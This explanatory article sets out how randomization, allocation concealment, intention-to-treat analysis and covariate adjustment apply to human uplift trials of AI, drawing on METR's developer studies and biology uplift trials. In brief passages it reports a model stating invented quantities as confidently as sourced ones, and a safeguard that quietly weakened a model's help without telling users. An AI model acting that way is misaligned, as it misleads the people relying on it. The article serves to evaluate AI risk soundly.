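# Applying clinical trial safeguards to experiments on how people use AI

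## Why do AI safety claims rest on experiments with people?

A human uplift study measures how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Most are randomized controlled trials (RCTs), in which researchers randomly assign people to do the task with or without the system, then compare the results. AI companies, government institutes and academics run some of these studies to learn whether a system makes dangerous work easier, and others to learn whether it helps programmers, students or patients. The method draws heavily on medicine, where researchers have spent decades learning how trials can produce misleading results and which safeguards help.

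A typical safety claim about a new model is that it does not materially help a novice do something dangerous, such as produce a harmful virus. The claim is about the difference between what a novice can do with the model and what the same novice could do with a search engine. Developers mostly test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a model answers on its own. Because no novice takes part, benchmark scores do not measure what a novice can do either with the model or without it.

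The distinction became pressing in early 2025, when AI systems began to overtake experts on biology benchmarks. OpenAI's o3, a large language model (LLM, the kind of text-producing system behind ChatGPT), beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. But it was unclear whether beginners could turn such answers into laboratory work. That summer, Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, gave 153 beginners a laboratory to work in. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant difference in completed work between those with LLMs and those with only the internet. The effect of LLMs depends on the task, though. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), LLM access raised novices'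 accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%.

LLMs score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use either an LLM or a source of their own choosing to work out what was wrong with a patient in a written scenario and what to do about it. People did better with online searches or their own judgment than with an LLM. The researchers then read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or wrong information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading information back (Nature Asia, 2026). Benchmarks and simulated users had failed to predict these problems. The models in the trial, including GPT-4o, are now old, so the result is a poor guide to how well people would do with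 today's chatbots, but it is better evidence that exam scores can be a bad predictor of how much a model helps people.

Newer models may close part of the gap. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the Active Site transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models had given wrong advice at important points and responded badly to poorly worded questions. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift, but measuring how much more would require another trial with people.

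### Other questions of the same form

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, define uplift as a change in human performance relative to what would have happened without the AI. This change can be negative. They also call the term "human uplift study" a misnomer, since some of these studies find no improvement.

Researchers use experiments with people to study persuasion as well as dangerous biology. A benchmark can grade the text of an argument, but it can't measure whether the argument changes a reader's mind. In *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (2024), Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues made an early case for using such experiments to study both persuasion and over-reliance, which is people's tendency to accept AI output they should question. Google DeepMind now counts harmful manipulation among the misuse risks in its safety framework, according to *Google DeepMind’s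 Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the April 2026 text.

Over-reliance affects whether people can oversee AI systems. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a model's falsehoods may do no harm if users consistently notice and reject them, but this can be hard to do. People who tested Claude Mythos 5 on chemistry for its developer, Anthropic, in 2026 reported that the model presented calculated quantities with equal confidence whether it had sourced, interpolated or invented them. The testers could tell which was which only by redoing the calculation. Finding out how often ordinary users would do the same requires an experiment.

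One of Anthropic's risk thresholds concerns AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. In June 2026, the company judged that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the company's own pace of progress, based on the model's shortcomings in daily use and the trend in a capability index. When Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about a newer model in November, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), citing a METR estimate that AI was already speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. Both judgments depend on an estimate of how fast the same staff would have worked without the model, which nobody can observe directly.

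### A small invented trial

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI system helps beginners with laboratory work. They recruit 100 people who have never worked in a laboratory and ask each to grow a harmless yeast culture to a set standard within a day. They randomly split the participants into two groups of 50, called *arms*. The AI arm can use the AI system, while the control arm has only the internet. An *outcome* is anything the researchers measure afterwards. The *primary outcome* is the one they name in advance as the main test, which here is whether the culture meets the standard.

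Some of the recruits brew beer at home. Brewing experience is a *covariate*, a characteristic measured before assignment that may predict the outcome. If the researchers had let people choose their own arm, the home brewers might have chosen the AI, and the AI arm would have done better even if the system were useless. Brewing experience would then have been a *confounder*, something that influences both who gets the treatment and how well they do.

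By the end of the day, 20 people in the AI arm have succeeded and 12 in the control arm, or 40% against 24%, a gap of 16 percentage points. The *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least this wide if the AI made no difference, is about 0.09. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this result is not significant. Because they calculate the p-value by assuming that the AI makes no difference, it does not mean there is a 9% chance that the AI is useless. The 95% *confidence interval* runs from about −2 to +34 points. Researchers calculate it by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of every 100 such trials. The result is therefore compatible with effects ranging from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling of the success rate.

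*Power* is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. If the AI raises the success rate from 24% to 40%, a trial with 100 people will find a statistically significant difference only about 40% of the time. Researchers would need roughly 265 people to reach 80% power, a common target. An AI developer that runs too small a trial may fail to show that its product is dangerous and can take that as good news, whereas a drug company usually hurts itself this way because it fails to show that its product works.

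### Four safeguards from medicine

Random assignment prevents confounding because who gets the AI does not depend on skill or enthusiasm. Covariate adjustment removes the variation in results that is explained by differences between participants at the start, which makes a real effect easier to detect. Fixing the adjustment in advance stops researchers from trying different versions until they get a result they like. Blinding keeps people who could sway the result, such as graders, from knowing who had the AI, so that their expectations do not affect the scores. Registration creates a dated record of the study's plan before data collection starts, which makes it harder to replace the planned outcome with whichever one came out best.

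Medicine adopted clinical trial safeguards because almost everyone involved in a treatment has some reason to want it to succeed. Patients want to get well, doctors want to have helped, and manufacturers have money at stake. Many patients also recover without treatment, so a worthless remedy can seem to work, even to honest people.

Uplift studies test people, whereas benchmarks test a fixed model in controlled conditions. People differ in skill, motivation and familiarity with AI, often in ways that researchers have not thought to measure. Random assignment balances both measured and unmeasured differences on average, which statistical correction of non-randomized data cannot guarantee. But mistakes in running a trial can easily undermine its results. Dropping participants after the start, for instance, can undo the balance, and the resulting bias may be of any size and in either direction.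 Medicine already has reporting checklists and statistical guidance for randomized trials. The argument for applying these safeguards to uplift studies is that both fields test technologies that can hurt people and produce evidence that officials must act on, so AI researchers can learn from medicine's experience.

One reasonable objection to using clinical trials as a model is that chatbots differ from drugs. Economists and psychologists also run field experiments, and some of their practices may suit AI better. Paskov and colleagues name medicine, psychology and economics as fields whose experience uplift researchers have barely used. They also find that some problems, such as a provider updating its model halfway through a study, have little precedent in any of these fields.

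### What depends on the results

Decisions to release AI models rest, at least in part, on experiments with people. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that the company would not launch a model that was reaching a critical capability level without appropriate mitigations. Anthropic lists uplift trials among its evidence for such judgements, alongside automated tests, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, and outside assessments. Its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons is defined in terms of uplift, as whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

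Anthropic no longer makes the reassuring claim about novices for its strongest models. In June 2026, the company could not say with full confidence whether Claude Mythos 5 had passed the threshold, so it treated the model as though it had. It put filters on the public version and planned to give only vetted users access to the full biological capabilities. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The main dispute now is whether a model can stand in for the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The evidence from trials with people included one trial with five teams of three and another with ten chemists.

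Mowshowitz agreed with the corresponding decision on Mythos 5.2 in November but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. The complaint is fair, and familiar in clinical research, because a standard that nobody fixes beforehand can shift with the results. In one exercise with Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in the 16 hours allowed without the model. They may be right, but they were guessing, and a control arm would have measured how people did without it.

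According to Paskov and colleagues, writing in May 2026, the EU AI Act mandates evaluations of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones), while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require public reporting of safety evaluations. But a developer can evaluate a model without human participants, and many have. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers and listed a human uplift trial for only one, Anthropic.

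### The field in 2025

The Center for Global Development describes a boom in registered trials of AI in economics, and reports that Anthropic has committed $200 million to fund large RCTs and programme evaluations. Safety studies are harder to count because some never become public. The most detailed account comes from interviews that Paskov and colleagues, a team led from the US research organisation RAND, held in July and August 2025. They used published studies and referrals to find people who had run or were running uplift studies with LLMs, approached 53 of them, and interviewed 16.

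The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of which were RCTs with at least two arms. Six dealt mainly with biology or biological risk, and seven tried to gauge worst-case misuse by an attacker. Twelve of the research teams included subject-matter experts, and eight included social scientists. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110 and only three studies above 1,000. A study of median size with two equal arms and a yes-or-no outcome would have had about as much statistical power as the invented yeast trial.

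Nine of the 16 studies were already public and four were under review. The researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for proprietary or security reasons. Even when companies publish reports, one interviewee complained, readers often can't tell whether participants had a day or a week for the task. These figures are not a full count, because they cover only studies worked on by the 16 people who agreed to be interviewed, most of them in the United States. Despite repeated invitations, only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the sample has the least coverage of the in-house trials that feed most directly into release decisions.

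## What does random assignment secure, and what undermines it when the treatment is AI?

Random assignment balances the arms on average, even in traits that no questionnaire would detect, because it doesn't depend on anything about the participants. If a properly run trial finds a difference between the arms, the cause is either the AI or chance, and statisticians can calculate how big a difference chance usually makes.

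In a small trial, chance can leave the arms unbalanced. Suppose that 20 of the 100 people in the yeast trial brew beer at home. An even split would put ten in each arm, but about one random assignment in five produces a split of 13 to 7 or worse. If home brewers succeed 60% of the time and everyone else 20%, a 13 to 7 split makes the arms' expected success rates differ by almost five percentage points even when the AI is useless. In a trial with 1,000 people and 200 brewers, a split of 130 to 70 or worse would occur less than once in 100,000 assignments.

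The p-value and the confidence interval account for this kind of luck, which is part of why the interval in the yeast trial was so wide, but they don't account for bias. If keen people can talk their way into the AI arm, recruiting ten times as many participants narrows the interval without removing the bias.

### Ways of drawing lots

Simple randomization assigns each person or task by a separate coin toss. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial that used this method for most of its run. Sixteen programmers listed real tasks from their own projects, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. This split is consistent with chance, since a fair coin produces one at least as uneven about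 one time in ten. The imbalance reduces precision roughly as much as losing three of the 246 tasks would.

Blocked randomization keeps the arms similar in size. In each block of four, two people get the AI and two don't, and software randomizes the order, so the arms never differ by more than two people. This suits trials that enrol people over weeks or months, because both arms then contain similar numbers of early and late recruits, and the public's growing familiarity with AI isn't mistaken for an effect of the treatment.

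Stratified randomization first sorts people by some characteristic, then draws lots separately within each group, or stratum. In the yeast trial, it would put ten home brewers in each arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends measuring participants' subject expertise and AI literacy before the draw, and using blocks within strata in any trial with fewer than 500 people. Stratifying on five yes-or-no characteristics would split a trial of 100 people into 32 strata of about three people each, so it makes sense to use only the one or two characteristics most likely to matter.

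Cluster randomization assigns whole classes, laboratories or teams. It suits settings where people would share what the AI told them, but it requires more participants. People in the same class tend to get similar results, so each extra classmate adds less information than a stranger would. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of people per cluster and *ρ* measures how alike results are within a cluster, from 0 to 1. For 300 students in ten classes of 30, with *ρ* at 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so the trial has about as much statistical information as one with 77 unconnected students.

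METR randomized tasks rather than people. Each programmer did some tasks with AI and some without, so differences in skill between programmers largely cancelled out, and 16 people were enough for a usable trial. But a programmer may carry something learned from the AI into the next task. The design also requires people who will agree to do half their work without AI, and within a year METR was struggling to find them.

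### Hiding the next assignment

Random assignment may not produce comparable groups if the person enrolling participants can see the next assignment. If the recruiter for the yeast trial knows that the next place is in the AI arm, they might give it to a promising candidate but tell a hesitant one that the study is full and to come back tomorrow. Allocation concealment prevents this by keeping the next assignment hidden until enrolment is final. It is possible even when everyone can see afterwards who has the AI.

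*Empirical Evidence of Bias* (Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues, 1995) measured how much concealment matters in medicine by comparing 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials. Trials with inadequate concealment exaggerated the benefit of treatment by 41% on average, measured in odds, relative to trials with adequate concealment. A bias of that size would make a worthless treatment appear to cut the odds of a bad outcome by about two-fifths. Trials whose reports were too vague to show whether concealment was adequate exaggerated the benefit by 30%.

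Later estimates are lower. In *Influence of Reported Study Design Characteristics on Intervention Effect Estimates From Randomized, Controlled Trials*, Savović, Jones and colleagues (2012) combined data on 1,973 trials and estimated that inadequate or unclear concealment exaggerated treatment effects by about 7% on average, and by about 15% where the outcome depended on someone's judgement. Trials with poor concealment often have other faults, so concealment may not account for all of the difference. The 15% figure is more relevant to the many uplift studies that rely on graders' judgement.

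Concealment is easy in an AI trial because software can hide each assignment until the participant has completed the entry questionnaire and signed up. METR's programmers had to write down each task before it was randomly assigned to a condition, so they couldn't save the easy tasks for one condition. Assigning people in blocks takes a little more care. If a recruiter knows that blocks contain four people and has seen the first two people in a block go to the AI arm, the recruiter can tell that the next two will be controls. Varying the block size at random prevents this. *Principles and Guidelines* also has researchers record the software, the random seed, who ran the draw and how they concealed it. Hong and colleagues used a public randomness procedure for their laboratory trial.

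### Keeping people in the arm they drew

Some participants ignore their assignment, for example by never opening the AI. Leaving them out of the analysis can make the AI appear to have an effect when it has none.

Suppose the AI in the yeast trial is useless and 12 of the 50 people in each arm succeed. In the AI arm, 15 people get discouraged early and never open the system, and only one of them succeeds. In the control arm, ten of the most determined people secretly use AI, and six of them succeed, as they would have without it. The result depends on how the researchers count these 25 people in the analysis.

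| Analysis | AI | No AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the arm they drew | 12 of 50 (24%) | 12 of 50 (24%) | 0 points |
| Rule-breakers left out | 11 of 35 (31%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 16 points |
| Everyone grouped by what they did | 17 of 45 (38%) | 7 of 55 (13%) | 25 points |

Excluding people who didn't follow their assignment removes discouraged people from the AI arm and determined people from the control arm, so the useless system appears to double the success rate. Regrouping people by whether they used the AI makes the error worse, because people are then choosing their own arm.

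An intention-to-treat analysis (top row) compares everyone in the groups they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the AI. It measures the effect of giving people access to an AI, which is often the effect that matters for a release decision, since some users of a released model will also give up on it. When the AI does help, however, the measured difference between the groups shrinks if some people with access don't use it or some people in the control group secretly do. Like a small sample, this helps a developer that hopes to show its model is harmless.

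Researchers can estimate the effect of using AI by dividing the intention-to-treat gap by the difference in AI use between the arms. If the gap is 10 points, and 90% of the AI arm and 20% of the control arm used AI, the estimate is 10 ÷ (0.9 − 0.2), or about 14 points. This estimate applies only to people whose use of AI depended on their assignment. It also assumes that assignment affects results only through AI use, which would be false if, say, people in the control arm gave up because they were disappointed with their assignment. *Principles and Guidelines* makes intention-to-treat the main analysis and this estimate a secondary check.

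### Controls who use AI anyway

One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues contrasted AI trials with most drug trials, where control patients can't get the drug. The researcher expected much more cheating in AI trials, especially when the control arm has internet access and participants can open a chatbot in another tab.

Even moderate contamination can greatly increase the number of people a trial needs. In the yeast trial, the AI was supposed to raise the success rate from 24% to 40%. If a fifth of the controls secretly use it and benefit as much as the treatment arm, the control arm's rate rises to about 27% and the gap shrinks from 16 points to 13. The researchers would then need roughly 425 people to reach 80% power, up from 265.

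Some contamination occurs even when participants follow the rules. METR banned generative AI on half of its tasks but still allowed search engines, some of which use AI. Banning search engines too would have meant comparing AI with a way of working that hardly anyone still uses. Researchers have to decide which comparison they want and state what the control arm could use, because "no AI" can mean different things in different studies.

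Through spillover, people in the control arm get AI's help indirectly, when AI users pass on prompts, strategies or answers. This is especially likely in classrooms, laboratories and workplaces. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees saw a trade-off between realism and control. Following people for months in their ordinary workplace shows more about real use than supervising them in a room for an afternoon, but it also gives them more chances to cheat and share.

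The interviewees suggested several remedies. Researchers can lend participants restricted laptops or block AI sites on the network. They can keep the groups apart by recruiting people who are unlikely to meet or by scheduling each group at a different time. They can also log what participants use, and afterwards offer an amnesty in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Several interviewees thought giving people a reason to comply was more important than catching them.

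Two of these remedies can bias the result. Scheduling the arms at different times stops people from sharing, but if the AI arm works in March and the control arm in May, anything that changed in between could also explain the result. Separating people by place avoids this problem. The interviewees also proposed using monitoring and amnesties to remove violators' data, which is the mistake in the second row of the table. The most determined control participants are probably the most likely to cheat, so removing them makes the remaining controls look worse. It is better to use logs and confessions to measure how much contamination there was, keep everyone in the main analysis, and report any analysis that excludes the people who cheated as a secondary result.

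### Models that change during the study

Unlike a pill, which stays the same throughout a trial, an AI model can change during an experiment. Its provider can alter the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters at any time, often without telling anyone. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees was designing an experiment around publicly available models that could run code and install software tools. The same model then began refusing many more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. The interviewee said that researchers would be "comparing apples and oranges" if a change like this went unnoticed during a three-month study.

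Some changes affect every user of an AI at once. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, suspended access three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1, according to a notice reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). A trial of Fable 5 running that month would have lost its treatment for nearly three weeks. The comparison between the arms would still have been fair if both worked over the same dates, because random assignment decided who was exposed to the interruption. But the trial would have measured the effect of an AI that was available for only part of the study, which is probably not the effect it was designed to measure.

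Other changes affect only some users. At its release, Fable 5 had a safeguard that would detect requests aimed at developing frontier AI models and make its help less effective without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic changed the safeguard so that flagged requests would visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8, as Willison reported. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Earlier that year, developers had complained that unannounced changes to Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had made it worse.

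Under a safeguard like this, two people in the same AI arm can be using systems of different strength. Paskov and colleagues treat uneven exposure as a threat to the validity of the comparison, because the treatment is no longer the same for everyone. How serious the threat is depends on the research question. If researchers want the average effect of access to the product as sold, filters included, random assignment still protects the comparison with the control arm. Comparisons within the AI arm are less reliable. The people who triggered the filter were probably attempting the hardest work, so any difference between them and the rest combines the filter's effect with differences between the people. In a trial that compares two AI models, an update that reaches only one of them also undermines the comparison.

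The best remedy for a model that changes mid-study is a pinned version, a dated copy that the provider agrees not to change until the study ends. The agreement has to cover the filters and hidden instructions as well as the model. Outside researchers who can't get such an agreement can at least log which version served each session, keep the study short and run both arms at the same time. The drawback of pinning is that the public may be using a different system by the time the results come out.

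### METR's trial of software developers

METR's early-2025 trial ran into several of these problems on a small scale, and the researchers checked for most of them. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each task was typically a bug fix or a new feature that took about two hours. The developers forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and then software randomly allowed or barred AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

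Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers' own forecasts suggested that the AI tasks were slightly harder by chance, and the estimate adjusts for this. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning predicted 38%.

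In explaining how it presented the result, METR described the gap between the developers' beliefs and the measured effect as a more robust finding than the slowdown itself. The confidence interval for the slowdown comes close to zero, but the developers' estimate of a 20% saving lies far outside it. This is a problem for any safety assessment that asks participants how they would have done without the model, as the exercise with Mythos 5.2 did. The developers were experts who had done tasks both with and without AI, and they still got the direction of the effect wrong.

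In screen recordings, Becker and colleagues found that developers had used AI on 3 of 54 AI-disallowed tasks (about 6%). Violations at that rate would hide part of a slowdown, so they can't have created one. Developers didn't get to seven of their AI-disallowed tasks and six of their AI-allowed ones. Among developers who finished everything, the slowdown was 21%. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, 11 of them because the work proved too hard, and the researchers' review found no sign that the random assignment influenced those decisions. The times were self-reported, but recordings of the same tasks showed a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the self-reports.

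One gap remains because developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI. If they did the tasks without AI while fresh and the tasks with AI when tired, AI would look worse than it was. No developer reported doing this, but the researchers couldn't rule it out.

The slowdown applies to a narrow setting. These developers knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from an AI, and Becker and colleagues warned against extending the result to other programmers or later models. Programming tools have improved enormously since then, so the trial provides very little evidence about how much AI helps developers now.

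### Why the follow-up failed

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers (ten of them from the original group), and more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, though the returning developers' change from slower to faster with AI suggests the tools had become more useful.

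METR's Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) called these numbers an unreliable signal in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, mainly because more and more developers were refusing to take part in a study that would make them work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation further.

Among the developers who did join, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Allocation concealment did not prevent this, because even though nobody knew a task's assignment in advance, a 50% chance of losing the AI was enough to deter them from submitting it.

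The choice of which tasks to submit can greatly change the measured effect of AI. Suppose a developer has eight ordinary tasks that take 2 hours each without AI and 1.8 hours with it, and two big ones that take 20 hours each without AI and 2 hours with it. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the trial will correctly find a saving of 10% on those tasks, but that figure is a very poor estimate of the saving across the developer's work as a whole.

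A reanalysis of METR's data supports the same conclusion. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across all the tasks, but 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests that developers can tell to some extent where AI will help, in which case the tasks they withheld would probably have shown bigger gains. But nobody can measure those gains from data that doesn't include the tasks.

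Developers who refuse to join a study or withhold tasks from it do so before random assignment. The comparison is still fair for the tasks that remain, but it describes only those tasks and the developers who took part. METR says that this selection probably biases its estimate downwards, which is true if the aim is to measure the effect on all developers and all their work.

Unfinished tasks are a different problem because they arise after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to complete tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of them. This can bias the comparison even for the tasks in the study. Suppose AI makes no difference and each condition gets four 1-hour tasks and four 3-hour tasks. If developers abandon two of the long tasks when they can't use AI, the tasks they finish without AI take 1 hour 40 minutes on average, compared with 2 hours with AI,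 so AI appears to slow people down by 20%. If they abandon two short tasks instead, AI appears to speed people up.

METR judged the unfinished tasks to be a less severe problem than the missing developers and tasks. That may well be right for this trial, but in general unequal completion is the more serious concern, because describing the sample carefully can't fix it. Intention-to-treat analysis doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an unfinished task has no completion time. Researchers can instead try to collect the missing results, or choose an outcome that every task has, such as whether the developer finished it within a week.

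The newer tools also made time hard to measure. Developers had an AI agent work on one task and did something else while they waited, so it was unclear how much time they spent on each task. Some reported choosing different kinds of work, or producing work of different quality, when they had AI. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

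### Measuring uplift when nobody will give up AI

METR considered several new designs. Shorter, more intensive and better-paid experiments might persuade people to follow the rules. Randomizing developers instead of tasks would stop them from picking which tasks to submit, but it would reduce the trial's statistical power and put off even more people, because they might have to do all their work without AI. Giving everyone the same task would also prevent cherry-picking, but it would make the experiment less realistic.

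Researchers can also study AI's effects without random assignment. Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal performance data, staffing and computing records, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

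Because the study had no control group, that 80% depends on the team's judgement about what else had changed at the company. Outsiders can't easily check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team had unusually good access for the field, and the study covered real work inside a leading laboratory, which no trial has done at that scale. The study is reasonable evidence that research there has sped up, but much weaker evidence of how much of the speedup is due to AI.

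METR's newest experiment brings back random assignment without asking anyone to give up AI. The pilot, published on November 30 as *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave every participant eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

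Because the task was fixed, nobody could hold back the jobs where AI helps most, and people have less reason to refuse when both arms get a capable model. The design could suit safety questions about whether a new model adds risk beyond that of models already released. But it measures only the difference between two models on one task, not how much either helps compared with working alone.

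## How does adjusting for participants' starting differences sharpen a result?

Even a fair draw can put more of the able people in one arm. Covariate adjustment estimates how much of the gap between the arms comes from that luck and subtracts it. The usual tool is a regression, which finds the equation that best fits the data:

*Y* = *a* + *bT* + *cX* + error

Here *Y* is a participant's outcome, such as a score out of 100. *T* is 1 for people in the AI arm and 0 for controls. *X* is the covariate, such as the score on a test that everyone took before being randomly assigned. *c* is how many outcome points go with each extra point on that pre-test, and *a* is the predicted outcome for a control who scored zero on it. The error is the part of the outcome that the equation doesn't explain. Researchers mainly want to know *b*, the difference in outcome that access to the AI makes for people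 with the same pre-test score.

Suppose the AI arm scores 8 points higher than the controls on the outcome, but by chance it scored 4 points higher on the pre-test. If each pre-test point predicts 0.7 points on the outcome, the head start accounts for 2.8 of the 8 points and the adjusted estimate is 5.2. If the controls had scored higher on the pre-test instead, adjustment would have raised the estimate. Over many trials, adjustment makes the estimates cluster more tightly around the true effect.

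Adjustment sharpens the result more when the covariate *X* better predicts the outcome *Y*. If outcomes within each arm have variance *σ*² (the square of the standard deviation) and each arm has *n* people, the unadjusted gap between the arms has variance 2*σ*²/*n*. A covariate whose correlation with the outcome is *r* explains a share *R*² = *r*² of the variance within the arms. Adjustment removes that share, so the variance of the adjusted estimate *b* falls to about 2*σ*²(1 − *R*²)/*n*. The number of people the trial needs falls in the same proportion.

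The usual formula for the number of people per arm is 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(1 − *R*²)/*d*². Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power target. Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation takes about 63 people per arm without a covariate, and about 32 with a pre-test that correlates 0.7 with the outcome.

| Correlation with outcome | Variance explained | People needed per arm | Width of confidence interval, same sample |
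|---|---|---|---|
| No covariate | 0% | 63 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 57 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 47 | 87% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 32 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 12 | 44% |

The bottom row somewhat overstates the savings, because the formula ignores the error added by estimating *c* from so few people. The top rows show that adjusting for a weak covariate saves very few participants. In the yeast trial, if home brewers succeed 60% of the time and everyone else 20%, home brewing explains about 13% of the variance in success, so adjusting for it saves roughly one participant in eight.

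Gains in real trials are often modest too. Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, reanalysed part of an experiment at a Canadian university that offered 58 men study support plus cash for good grades, and 99 men the support alone. Adjusting for high-school grades cut the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's random error) from 0.158 to 0.146 grade points, about the same reduction as adding 27 students to the experiment would have given.

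### What to measure before the draw

The best predictor of how people will do on a task is usually how they did on a similar one. Lin cites a review of eight social experiments. Covariates explained more than 30% of the variance only for standardized test scores and medical costs, and only when the covariates included an earlier measurement of the same outcome. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore recommends that AI researchers test people on the task before assigning them to groups and use that score as a covariate. It also recommends recording education, experience, motivation and previous use of AI.

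The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives drug companies similar advice in *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023). It says they should choose the covariates they expect to be most strongly associated with the outcome, based on the literature or their own earlier trials. Adding a covariate helps less when it overlaps with one already chosen. In a biology trial, a degree in the subject, years of laboratory work and a pre-test score would probably all measure much the same thing, so the pre-test may be enough.

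An hour-long pre-test costs much less than recruiting 31 more people per arm, especially if each of them will spend weeks in a laboratory. But in the trials that matter most for safety, every participant may be a complete novice. Nearly all of them would then fail a pre-test on the real task, so their scores would predict almost nothing about how they do in the trial. Researchers would do better to test something that novices can partly do, such as following a written protocol or spotting an error in one.

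METR's early-2025 trial used the developers' forecasts instead of a pre-test. Becker and colleagues put each task's forecast time without AI into the regression:

log(time) = *α* + *β* × AI + *δ* × log(forecast) + error

AI is 1 if the coin toss allowed AI use and 0 if not. Logarithms make the regression compare ratios of times instead of differences in minutes, and *e*^*β* − 1 is the proportional change in completion time. For METR's slowdown of 19%, *β* is about 0.17.

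The tasks ranged from minutes to hours, so completion times would have varied widely with or without AI. Becker and colleagues found the forecasts highly predictive of those times and say that including them substantially increased the trial's power. Adjustment only needs forecasts that distinguish long tasks from short ones, so it doesn't matter that the same developers were badly wrong about how much AI would help. If every forecast had been a third too low, the regression would have worked just as well, because *α* would have absorbed the error. The researchers also found a similar slowdown when they left the forecasts out, used the forecasts of time with AI instead, or added a separate term for each developer.

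### Does random assignment justify the regression?

The regression assumes that everyone gets the same benefit *b* and that the covariate has the same slope *c* in both arms, but random assignment guarantees neither. Freedman (2008), in *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments*, showed that when these assumptions fail and random assignment is the only source of chance, adjustment can make an estimate less precise, even in a very large trial. The standard errors that software reports by default can be too big or too small. Adjustment can also bias the estimate, although this bias shrinks faster than the random error as the trial grows.

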